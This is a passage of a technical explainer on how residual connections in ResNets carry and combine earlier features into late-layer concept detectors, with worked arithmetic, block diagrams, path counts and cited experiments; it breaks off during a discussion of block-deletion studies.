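# How residual connections combine earlier features into late-layer concept detectors in convolutional image networks

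## Convolutional networks, units and concept detectors

A convolutional neural network labels an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Training sets the weights used in that arithmetic. A program runs labelled photographs through the network and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. After training, some of the values inside the network track things people can name, such as wheels, fur or dog heads. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network with skip connections, which carry the input of a few layers past them and add it to their output. A late detector for "dog head" in such a network might therefore be partly a sum of features computed many layers earlier.

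### Convolution, ReLU and batch normalization

An image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe what happens at each stop: every kernel weight multiplies the input value beneath it, and the products add up to one output number. Take a 4×4 input in which a dark band (0) runs between two brighter columns (2), and a 3×3 kernel with −1 on the left and 1 on the right:

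```
input        kernel       output      after ReLU
2 0 0 2      -1 0 1       -6  6       0  6
2 0 0 2      -1 0 1       -6  6       0  6
2 0 0 2      -1 0 1
2 0 0 2
```

At the top left, the kernel covers columns with the values 2, 0 and 0. Each of the three rows contributes −2, so the sum is −6. One step to the right, it covers 0, 0 and 2, and the sum is 6. This kernel gives a high number where dark turns to bright from left to right, and a negative number where bright turns to dark. The output grid, called a feature map or channel, contains the result of one filter at every position. A 3×3 kernel fits into a 4×4 input in only 2×2 places, so networks usually add a border of zeros to the input to keep the size constant. To produce a smaller map, the network moves the kernel two positions at a time, which is called a stride of 2.

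Real layers have many input and output channels. Each output channel has a separate kernel for every input channel, and the results are summed at each position. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 kernels therefore has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. Every convolution combines features by addition in this way. ResNets also add each block's input to the output of its convolutions, in most blocks without applying any new weights to that input.

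The last column of the example shows the output of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The channel now marks only dark-to-bright edges. Without a nonlinear step like this between them, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, however many layers it had.

Between the convolution and the ReLU there is usually a batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. It shifts and rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

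y = γ · (x − mean) / √variance + β

If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 4, normalization turns an input of 6 into 1. Multiplying by γ = 3 and adding β = −1 then gives 2. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images, pooled over all positions of the channel. After training they are constants, so the whole step is one fixed multiplication and one fixed addition per channel. Anyone who examines a trained network can fold both into the weights of the preceding convolution.

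### Receptive fields

The region of the input image that can affect a given activation is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r for a chain of layers with kernel sizes k and strides s:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · … · sₗ₋₁

Two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels wide. If the first has stride 2, the second adds 4 pixels instead of 2, and the width is 7. For the final feature map of VGG-16, a 2014 network without residual connections, the formula gives 212 pixels. For ResNet-50 it gives 483, more than twice the width of the usual 224-pixel input image. When a network has several paths from image to output, as a ResNet does, its receptive field is that of the path with the largest one. Shorter paths carry values computed from smaller regions, and the residual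 addition sums these with the values from longer paths.

Pixels near the middle of a unit's theoretical receptive field influence its activation more than pixels at the edge, because they have more paths to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve and covers only a fraction of the theoretical field. A late activation that could depend on the whole photograph may therefore depend mostly on one patch of it.

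### Units and the evidence for what they detect

A unit is a channel treated as a single detector, and its feature is the visual pattern it responds to. A concept detector is a unit whose activation reliably indicates a concept people can name. Researchers test for this by comparing activations with labelled images. *Curve Detectors* points out that the training objective is to classify images, and that no term in it rewards meaningful units. Any claim that a unit detects cars therefore needs separate evidence.

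One kind of evidence is a feature visualization, an image optimized to activate a chosen unit strongly. The method in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels, following the gradient to increase the activation. The target can be a whole channel or a single position in it, such as the centre neuron. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalize such noise, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. Patterns in the final image are there because they raised the activation or because the constraints favoured them.

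The other common evidence is top-activating images, the photographs in a dataset on which the unit reaches its highest values. These show real scenes, but the top photographs for a wheel unit will also contain a lot of asphalt, and it is impossible to tell from them alone which of the two the unit responds to. Comparing top photographs with optimized images helps correct misreadings of both. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from Google, the optimized image had two eyes and looked like the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of optimized images included some without eyes, and the top photographs included a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. The unit responded mostly to fur texture, so "dog head" would have been the wrong label.

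Pictures of either kind show what excites a unit, but not whether anything later in the network depends on it. To test that, researchers use ablation, which means removing a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its mean and seeing what changes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes how to trace connections by ablating a feature in one layer and finding the activations in the next layer that change most. The choice of replacement value can affect the result. If a channel normally sits around 5, zero is an unusual input for the layers that follow, and some of the damage may come from that rather than from the missing feature.

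### A car detector without skip connections

In *Thread: Circuits*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) begin from what they call the original narrative of deep learning, in which each neuron builds on features from the previous layer. Researchers have traced this process most closely in InceptionV1. The network has nine main modules, which *Summit* (2019) lists as mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs several convolutions in parallel and concatenates their outputs as separate channels.

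Features grow more complex with depth. In the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, the units of mixed3a and mixed3b show local textures. Parts of objects, such as dog eyes, appear in mixed4a, and by mixed4c there are units for wheels, palm trees and houses.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a car detector in mixed4c back through its weights to units in the previous layer that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Each connection is a small grid of weights, so the position of each part also matters. Windows excite the car detector near the top of the kernel's area, and wheels excite it near the bottom. A toy example shows how a unit can respond to a combination of parts rather than to any one of them. If each part has a weight of 1 and the unit has an offset of −2, a window alone yields 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A window and body together still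 yield 0. The sum reaches 1 and passes through the ReLU only when the wheels are present too.

Weights read in this way show which inputs can excite the unit, but not how much each contributes to the unit's activation on real photographs. The reading is also approximate, because many connections in InceptionV1 run through a 1×1 convolution and then a larger one, and Olah and colleagues multiply their weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

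In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature across several units that respond mainly to dogs, rather than passing it to another clean car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suspect it saves units, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and later layers can usually distinguish them. Units that respond to unrelated things are called "polysemantic", and one in mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. This network has no skip connections, so a ResNet channel that carries two features does not by itself prove that the skip connection combined them.

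Not every feature has its own unit. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, separate models that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of these directions responded to curves at orientations that no single unit detected. Studies that examine one unit at a time will miss such features.

### Why deeper networks needed help

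If each layer builds on the last, more layers ought to allow more complex features. By 2015 the best ImageNet networks had between 16 and 30 layers, and simply adding more made them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, measured the effect on pairs of networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters, with and without skip connections. The figures are top-1 errors, the share of ImageNet validation images for which the highest-scoring class was wrong:

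| Layers | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the skip connections barely changed the final error, although the ResNet converged faster. At 34 layers, they reduced the error by 3.5 percentage points.

The 34-layer plain network also had higher error on the training images throughout training, so overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training images and then fails on new ones, does not explain its worse performance. This is surprising because, as Kaiming He and colleagues point out, inserting 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged into the trained 18-layer network would give a 34-layer network with the same error. A solution at least that good therefore exists, but training fails to find it. They made it easier for layers to pass their input on unchanged by adding the input of each group of layers to its output.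 The group then has to supply only the difference between its input and the desired output, and weights near zero leave the input nearly as it was.

The reason deep plain networks train poorly is less clear than many retellings suggest. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients, the shrinking of the training signal on its way back through many layers, were an unlikely cause. Their plain networks used batch normalization, and the gradients they checked had healthy sizes. Training for three times as many steps did not fix the problem either. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, and left the reason open. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, nevertheless credit ResNets with overcoming vanishing gradients, and *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026)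 attributes the failure to gradients that shrink or explode.

Skip connections reduce the rise in training loss that can come with added depth, but they don't always eliminate it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compared simplified networks of 32 and 44 layers after equal training. The extra 12 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in the plain version and by 1.51 in the residual one. This gap may somewhat overstate the benefit of the residual design, because the 44-layer plain network could be trained only at a tenth of the learning rate used for the others.

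A few months before ResNets, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had proposed a gated version of the same idea. A highway layer computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

where H(x) is the layer's new output and T(x) is a learned gate between 0 and 1. On handwritten digits, plain networks got markedly worse between 10 and 100 layers, while a 100-layer highway network trained about as well as the 10-layer plain one. The gate forces a trade. With an old value of 4, a new value of 10 and a gate of 0.25, the result is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, and opening the gate further lets in more of the new only by giving up some of the old. A ResNet would add the same two numbers at full strength and get 14. Srivastava and colleagues also looked inside trained highway networks and saw most values pass through many layers almost unchanged, so the carrying route remained in heavy use after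 training was over.

### The claim and its three questions

The claim that residual connections combine earlier features into late-layer concept detectors raises three questions that have to be answered separately.

1. Does the sum mix older and newer features? The addition always takes place, but one of its terms may be close to zero, or both may carry the same feature.
2. Do late concept detectors depend on that mixing? A dog-head unit could receive an old fur feature through the skip connection and mark dog heads just as well without it.
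3. Would the detectors form without skip connections? InceptionV1's car detector did, and Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in plain networks and in a ResNet alike, though they call their evidence across networks anecdotal. InceptionV1 is also an imperfect control. He and colleagues count one branch of its modules as a shortcut, and it differs from a ResNet in much else. A fair test needs two networks that differ only in the skip connection.

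## What a residual block computes

ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, two in each of its four stages. Before the first block, a 7×7 convolution and a max pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each small window, turn the photograph into 64 channels of 56×56 positions. After the last block, the network averages each of its 512 channels over all positions and passes the averages to a single layer of weights, which scores the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 has the same four resolutions, but more blocks and more channels:

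| Stage | Positions | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56×56 | 2 blocks, 64 channels | 3 blocks, 256 channels |
| 2 | 28×28 | 2 blocks, 128 channels | 4 blocks, 512 channels |
| 3 | 14×14 | 2 blocks, 256 channels | 6 blocks, 1,024 channels |
| 4 | 7×7 | 2 blocks, 512 channels | 3 blocks, 2,048 channels |

Researchers label a block by its stage and its position in the stage, counting positions from 0. Block 1.1 is the second block of stage 1, and block 4.1 is the last block of ResNet-18.

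### The basic block

Block 1.1 is a basic block, the kind that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 consist of. It does the following:

| Step | Shape of the result | Can values be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| In (the output of block 1.0) | 64×56×56 | no |
| 3×3 convolution | 64×56×56 | yes |
| Batch normalization | 64×56×56 | yes |
| ReLU | 64×56×56 | no |
| 3×3 convolution | 64×56×56 | yes |
| Batch normalization (Pre) | 64×56×56 | yes |
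| Addition of In | 64×56×56 | yes |
| ReLU (Post) | 64×56×56 | no |

The names In, Pre and Post come from Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*. For channel c at position p, the last two steps are

Post(c, p) = ReLU(In(c, p) + Pre(c, p))

The two convolutions have 2 × 36,864 = 73,728 weights between them, and the skip connection has none. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, a widely used implementation, the skip connection is two short lines. One stores the block's input as "identity", and the other adds it back near the end.

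Longon (2024) points out in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* that no ReLU comes between the last batch normalization and the addition, so Pre can lower a value as well as raise it. The ReLU between the two convolutions also matters. With a single convolution W and no ReLU, the block would compute x + Wx, which is a convolution with the identity added to its weights. He et al. saw no advantage in skip connections of that kind.

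The block computes Pre from In, so the two are not independent evidence. Its two 3×3 convolutions compute each Pre value from all 64 channels of In over a 5×5 patch. In stage 1, neighbouring positions are 4 pixels apart, so the receptive field of Pre is 16 pixels wider than that of In. The block then adds each In value to a Pre value computed from a larger region of the photograph around the same point.

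### Bottleneck and downsampling blocks

Stage 1 of ResNet-50 has 256 channels. Two 3×3 convolutions at that width would need about 1.18 million weights per block. ResNet-50 instead uses a bottleneck block with three convolutions:

1. A 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64 (16,384 weights).
2. A 3×3 convolution works on those 64 channels (36,864 weights).
3. Another 1×1 convolution expands 64 channels to 256 (16,384 weights).

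A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions. Batch normalization follows each convolution, and a ReLU follows each of the first two normalizations. The output of the third normalization is Pre. The addition and the final ReLU are the same as in the basic block.

The total is 69,632 weights, slightly fewer than in a basic block with 64 channels. If the skip connection had its own 1×1 convolution from 256 to 256 channels, it would add 65,536 weights and almost double the size of the block. The narrow middle also limits what a bottleneck block can add to its input, because all 256 values of Pre at each position are weighted sums of the same 64 numbers, plus constants. The block can therefore change every channel at once, but not all of them independently.

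A new stage begins with a downsampling block. Block 2.0 of ResNet-18, for example, takes a 64×56×56 input and produces a 128×28×28 output. Its first 3×3 convolution has a stride of 2 and 128 output channels, and the second keeps the resulting shape. Because the block's input has a different shape, the skip connection passes it through a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 and 128 output channels, followed by batch normalization. For this block, *In* means the result of that normalization.

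Unlike in the other blocks, each channel of In is therefore a learned mixture of all 64 old channels, and it can be negative because no ReLU comes between the normalization and the addition. The 1×1 kernel also moves two positions at a time, so it reads only one in four of the old positions. ResNet-50 needs a learned skip connection even in block 1.0, where the resolution stays the same but 64 channels become 256.

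He and colleagues also tried a version without these extra weights, in which the old channels keep their numbers and zeros fill the new ones. On ImageNet, a 34-layer ResNet of that kind had a top-1 error of 25.03%, against 24.52% with the learned 1×1 convolutions. The choice hardly affects accuracy, but it matters for tracing a feature through the network. With zero-filling, channel 12 of one stage continues as channel 12 of the next, a correspondence that learned convolutions don't preserve.

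The original ResNet-50 applies the stride of 2 in the bottleneck block's first 1×1 convolution, so the block's convolutions skip three quarters of the input positions, just as the skip connection does. PyTorch's version applies the stride in the 3×3 convolution, so its convolutions use every input position.

### Features meet only if they share a channel

The addition works channel by channel and position by position. Suppose that at one position of a photograph, channel 12 of the block's input is 3 because an earlier block detected fur there, and channel 40 is 0. The current block detects an ear and adds 2 to channel 40, leaving channel 12 unchanged. The sum therefore keeps both features in separate channels without combining them.

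If the block adds the ear evidence to channel 12 instead, that channel becomes 3 + 2 = 5, which combines the evidence for fur and ear. This requires the block's last convolution to have learned weights that put ear evidence into the fur channel. The ear evidence must also be at the same position as the fur evidence. If the ear is slightly above the fur, it contributes only if the convolutions shift its evidence down, which a kernel with off-centre weights can do.

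Features in different channels aren't combined until the next convolution, where a filter can read channels 12 and 40 together. InceptionV1's car detector combined windows, wheels and car bodies this way, without a skip connection. In a ResNet, the skip connection may still have helped by preserving the fur value until a later layer detected ears. "Residual connections combine features" can therefore mean that they add features within one channel or that they preserve a feature for a later convolution, and these two claims need different tests.

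The addition also ties together the channels of successive blocks. In a plain network, the order of the channels in each layer is arbitrary, so shuffling one layer's 64 channels and rearranging the next layer's weights to match would leave the network's outputs unchanged. In a residual stage, the same shuffle would have to apply to the output of every block, because channel 12 of one block is always added to channel 12 of the next. A feature that no block changes stays in its channel to the end of the stage.

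Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, studied a 34-layer ResNet and the same network without skip connections. They collected the image patches that most strongly activated a given channel at different depths of stage 1. They report that in the ResNet, the same channel responded to similar patterns in different layers, and they attribute this to the skip connection. This is weak evidence because they illustrate it with a single channel and do not measure the similarity.

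Kobayashi and Shouno also found that 13 of the 64 channels entering the ResNet's first block were silent, meaning zero on every validation image, compared with 2 in the plain network. Adding positive random noise to one randomly chosen silent channel at a time raised the ResNet's loss by 0.024, and adding it to all of them raised the loss by 1.27. In the plain network, the loss changed by less than 0.00001 in both cases. They suspect that the ResNet uses these channels for later features unlike those of the first layer. That would explain the damage, because the skip connection would carry the noise into channels that later blocks add to and use. In the plain network, only the next convolution receives the silent channels, and it can give them negligible weight. But Kobayashi and Shouno did not check what the later blocks add to these channels, and they trained only one network of each kind.

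### OR, AND and erasure

When two features do share a channel, the result depends on the offset, which comes from the learned shift β in the block's last batch normalization. Let a be the evidence for one feature in In, and b the evidence for another in Pre, each either 0 or 1. Lowering β by 1 changes Pre from b to b − 1 at every position of the channel.

| a (in In) | b (in Pre) | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
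|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without the offset, either feature activates the channel, like a logical OR, but the offset makes the channel require both, like an AND. An OR suits two versions of the same thing, as in the channels Longon describes where In responds to a small version of a pattern and Pre to a larger one, so Post responds to the pattern at either size. Parts that belong together, such as fur and an ear, suit an AND.

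Real activations can exceed 1, which makes the AND unreliable. With a = 3 and b = 0, the result is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the channel is active although only one feature is present. A larger offset would prevent this but would also suppress cases where both features are present but weak. To tell whether a unit behaves like an OR or an AND, researchers need to know how large In and Pre typically are on photographs.

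The second row of the table also shows how a block can erase a feature. There, a is 1 and Pre is −1, so the output is 0. Except in downsampling blocks, In is the output of an earlier ReLU and cannot be negative, so the sum can fall below zero only if Pre is negative and larger in size than In. If In is 3, a Pre of −2 reduces it to 1, and a Pre of −5 makes the sum −2, which the ReLU sets to 0.

A block can replace a feature exactly. Its convolutions receive In and can output −In plus a new feature, so the block's sum is In − In + new = new. Longon found mixed evidence in ResNet-18 on whether trained networks erase features this way.

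An experiment suggests that it is useful for blocks to be able to subtract. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested moving the final ReLU to just before the addition. The branch's output could then never be negative, so values in the stream could only stay the same or grow. Test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 6.61% to 7.84% for a 110-layer ResNet and from 5.93% to 6.14% for a 164-layer one. Moving the ReLU may also have hurt training for other reasons.

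### When the stream is a plain sum

In the 2015 ResNet block, a ReLU follows every addition, so the residual stream is only approximately a running total of what each block adds, although descriptions of ResNets often treat it as one.

Suppose a channel starts at 3, one block adds −5, and the next adds +4. A plain sum would give 3 − 5 + 4 = 2. The 2015 design applies a ReLU after each addition, so the first sum, −2, becomes 0, and the next block raises it to 4. If the same values were added in the opposite order, the channel would go from 3 to 7 to 2. Because the final value depends on the order, it can't be divided uniquely into contributions from each block.

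In the same paper, He and colleagues introduced a block without this problem. Its steps are the same, but normalization and ReLU come before each convolution rather than after it:

- **2015 block:** convolution, normalization, ReLU, convolution, normalization, addition, ReLU.
- **Pre-activation block (2016):** normalization, ReLU, convolution, normalization, ReLU, convolution, addition.

Nothing follows the addition, so the stream can hold negative values. In the example, the channel goes from 3 to −2 to 2. If xₗ is the stream before block l and F is the output of a block's convolutions, then the stream before a later block L is

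x_L = xₗ + F(xₗ) + F(xₗ₊₁) + … + F(x_L₋₁)

Every value in a late layer is a value from an early layer plus the outputs of all the blocks in between. Researchers can see how much each block contributed to a unit from that block's term in the sum.

This sum applies only within one stage, because a downsampling block replaces xₗ with a learned mixture. Each term also depends on the earlier ones, since every block computes its output from the stream it receives. Deleting one term from the sum therefore does not predict what the network would do without that block. The convolutions receive the stream after normalization and a ReLU, so a channel at −2 and a channel at −20 may give the next block's convolutions the same input.

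How much the ReLU in the 2015 block matters depends on depth. Kaiming He and colleagues monitored the sums and found that, after some training, they were more often above zero, where the ReLU changes nothing. In networks with 1,000 layers, the ReLU cut off values more often. The errors on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern:

| Layers | 2015 block | Pre-activation block |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 6.61% | 6.37% |
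| 164 | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 | 7.61% | 4.92% |

The clean sum accounts for only part of the gain. The new order also normalizes the input of every convolution, which seems to reduce overfitting. Moving only the ReLU, without the normalization, produced 110- and 164-layer networks that did about as well as the originals.

For a single channel at a single position, it is easy to check whether the plain-sum formula holds. If all the sums along a stage were positive on a given photograph, the ReLUs changed nothing there and the formula is exact. For a whole network, the formula generally fails. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, encountered this problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Some versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, which has no ReLU after its additions, and researchers have split the output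 of those versions into a sum of contributions from each layer. That method does not work for the ResNet versions, so Bu and Gandelsman broke down only the computation after the last block.

### Addition compared with concatenation

A network can also keep old features by placing them next to the new ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016) built DenseNet this way in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*. Each layer receives the channels of all earlier layers in its group and appends a small number of its own. If the group starts with k₀ channels and each layer adds k, layer l receives k₀ + k(l − 1) channels. With k₀ = 64 and k = 32, the sixth layer receives 64 + 5 × 32 = 224 channels, including the original 64, unchanged.

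*Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a later and longer version of the DenseNet paper, argues that addition may cancel useful features, since the two inputs cannot be recovered from their sum. A 5 in a ResNet channel could be 3 + 2 or 1 + 4. The inputs certainly cannot be recovered from a single channel alone, but less may be lost across all channels, because other channels can hold copies and Pre is a fixed function of In.

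If the next convolution has weight w for a channel, it computes w(In + Pre) = w·In + w·Pre, as long as the sum is positive, so the old feature (In) and the new one (Pre) get the same weight. After concatenation, each has its own weight, so a filter could respond to the old feature and be inhibited by the new one. A residual sum is thus equivalent to a concatenation in which the next layer must apply the same weights to both parts. Unlike concatenation, it keeps the number of channels constant.

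On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet with 100 layers and 0.8 million parameters had an error of 4.51%, slightly below the 4.62% of a pre-activation ResNet with 1,001 layers and 10.2 million parameters. But these networks differ in much more than how they combine features, so the comparison does not show that addition loses anything important.

### Can ordinary layers do the same?

A plain network can copy a feature too. This 3×3 kernel returns the value at its centre and ignores the neighbours:

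```
0 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 0
```

Meng, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *RMNet*, used such kernels to remove the skip connections from trained ResNets without changing their outputs. Their aim was to make the networks faster and easier to shrink. For a basic block with 64 channels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the first convolution 64 extra output channels, each with a centre-one kernel for one channel of In and zeros for the rest.
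2. Set the batch normalization of these channels so that it leaves them as they are. The scale γ equals the standard deviation and the shift β equals the mean.
3. Let the ReLU act on them. It changes nothing, because In is never negative.
4. Extend the second convolution so that it adds each copy to the matching output channel, again with centre-one kernels.

Two ordinary convolutions compute the result, Pre + In. This requires 64 extra channels in the middle of the block, which double its weights from 73,728 to 147,456. Most of the new weights are zero. Where the stream can be negative, an ordinary ReLU would set the negative values in the copy to zero, so Meng and colleagues replace it on the extra channels with a variant that lets negative values through.

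The converted network has no skip connections, but it contains every concept detector in the original ResNet, with the same activations on every image. So no detector requires a skip connection if the network has enough spare channels.

In *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) studied small fully connected networks with one hidden layer and no offsets. They proved that a ReLU network without a skip connection can match one with a skip connection and the same number of hidden units only for very special weights. The probability of choosing such weights at random is zero.

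A network with one input and one hidden unit shows why. The function x − ReLU(x) includes a skip connection, but it equals −ReLU(−x), which does not. If the weight changes slightly, to give x − 0.9 · ReLU(x), one unit can no longer reproduce the function without a skip connection, because the function slopes on both sides of zero and a single ReLU unit is always flat on one side. Two units can, since 0.1 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives the same values everywhere. In general, as many extra units as the network has inputs are enough for almost all weights, and Meng and colleagues add that many channels.

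The proof does not carry over directly to image networks. It covers inputs of either sign, but in most ResNet blocks In is never negative. For x ≥ 0, the example above is 0.1 · x, which one unit can compute. The proof also concerns exact equality, and a network of the same width might still approximate the function closely.

Some designs build the skip connection into the weights. In *DiracNets* (2017), each layer computes σ(x + Wx), where σ stands for normalization and ReLU. After training, the identity term that copies x merges with W into one kernel, which leaves a plain network. A ResNet block, in the simplified form used for the comparison, computes x + σ(Wx), so the only difference is that it doesn't apply σ to the copy of x.

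Whether skip connections bypass a ReLU seems to matter in deep networks. Meng and colleagues compared ResNets with RepVGG, whose skip connections bypass no ReLU and merge into the convolutions after training. On ImageNet, the 34-layer ResNet reached 74.4% accuracy and the 34-layer RepVGG reached 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, with 133 layers, the ResNet reached 79.6% and the RepVGG reached 41.4%. The deep RepVGG could represent a network that passes its input unchanged through most layers, but training did not make it as accurate as the ResNet.

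An experiment in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* shows the difference between what a network can represent and what it learns. Kaiming He and colleagues put a learned 1×1 convolution on all 54 skip connections of a 110-layer ResNet. The modified network could still represent everything the original could, since a 1×1 convolution can learn to copy its input. But its test error rose from 6.61% to 12.22%, and its training error also rose. The effect depends on depth too. In the 34-layer ImageNet network of 2015, which has 16 blocks, learned convolutions on every skip connection lowered the error slightly, from 24.52% to 24.19%.

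## Routes from early layers to a late unit

A value in a residual network can go through each block's convolutions or around them, so many paths lead from the first block to a late unit. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, counted these paths and argued that a ResNet behaves like a large collection of shallower networks. If that is right, an early feature could reach a late unit after very little processing.

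### Expanding three blocks

Let y₀ be the input of the first block and fᵢ the function that block i adds to its input. Leaving out the ReLU after the addition, each block computes yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁). Substituting each output into the next block gives

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The last line contains y₀ eight times, each time inside a different set of functions. The first y₀ is inside none of them because it has bypassed every block, while the last is inside f₁, f₂ and f₃ because it has gone through all three.

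Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. The number of paths that go through exactly k blocks is the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n, n! / (k!(n − k)!). With three blocks, one path skips them all, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. These counts follow a binomial distribution, so most paths go through about half the blocks. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 of them.

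### The 256 paths through ResNet-18

ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and therefore 2⁸ = 256 paths to its last layer. They differ in how much of the photograph they cover, which the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives for each path. The 7×7 convolution and the max pooling before the first block are common to all paths and produce a receptive field of 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 pixels. After that, every 3×3 convolution adds twice the distance between neighbouring positions in its input. This distance is 4 pixels in stage 1 and doubles with each new stage, so late blocks add much more than early ones:

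| Block | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels added | 16 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 | 128 |

Block 2.0, for example, adds 8 + 16 = 24 pixels to the receptive field, because its first convolution samples positions 4 pixels apart and its second samples positions 8 pixels apart. The eight blocks together add 424 pixels, so the longest path has a receptive field of 435 pixels. The 1×1 convolutions on the skip connections add nothing, so the shortest path's receptive field stays at 11 pixels.

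| Blocks on the path | Paths | Narrowest receptive field | Widest receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 27 | 139 |
| 2 | 28 | 43 | 235 |
| 3 | 56 | 67 | 299 |
| 4 | 70 | 99 | 347 |
| 5 | 56 | 147 | 379 |
| 6 | 28 | 211 | 403 |
| 7 | 8 | 307 | 419 |
| 8 | 1 | 435 | 435 |

Paths with the same number of blocks can have very different receptive fields. A path through the four blocks of stages 1 and 2 covers 99 pixels, while a path through the four blocks of stages 3 and 4 covers 347. Published receptive field sizes are usually those of the widest path only, so *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) also defines a minimum receptive field.

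In PyTorch's ResNet-18, early features reach the last stage only in transformed form. A fur feature from stage 1, for example, must pass through three downsampling blocks (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0) to reach a dog-head unit in stage 4. At each of these blocks, a path goes through either two 3×3 convolutions or the learned 1×1 convolution on the skip connection. Of the network's 256 paths, 32 take the 1×1 convolution all three times. One of these takes the skip connection at every block, but it still turns the 64 channels from before the first block into 512 learned mixtures. It also skips most positions, connecting the 7×7 positions of stage 4 to 49 patches of the photograph. Each patch is up to 11 pixels wide and centred about 32 pixels from the next, and together they cover about a tenth of the image.

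The skip connection into a block also carries only the previous block's output, not a selection of features from all depths. For a unit in block 4.1, this input, In, already contains what seven blocks have added. In collects the 128 paths that bypass the block's convolutions. These paths go through 3.5 blocks on average and have receptive fields from 11 to 307 pixels. Pre collects the other 128 paths, which go through the block's convolutions. They go through 4.5 blocks on average and have receptive fields from 139 to 435 pixels.

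Because all these receptive fields share a centre, short paths should make a unit more sensitive to the middle of its field. In *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections. The residual network put more weight on the central pixels. This adds to the central bias that Luo and colleagues described for convolutional networks in general.

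### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Counting paths does not show whether a trained network uses them. Veit and colleagues tested this on a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. They removed the convolutions of one block at a time, kept its skip connection, and measured the error without retraining. For comparison, they deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. They gave all its layers 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together.

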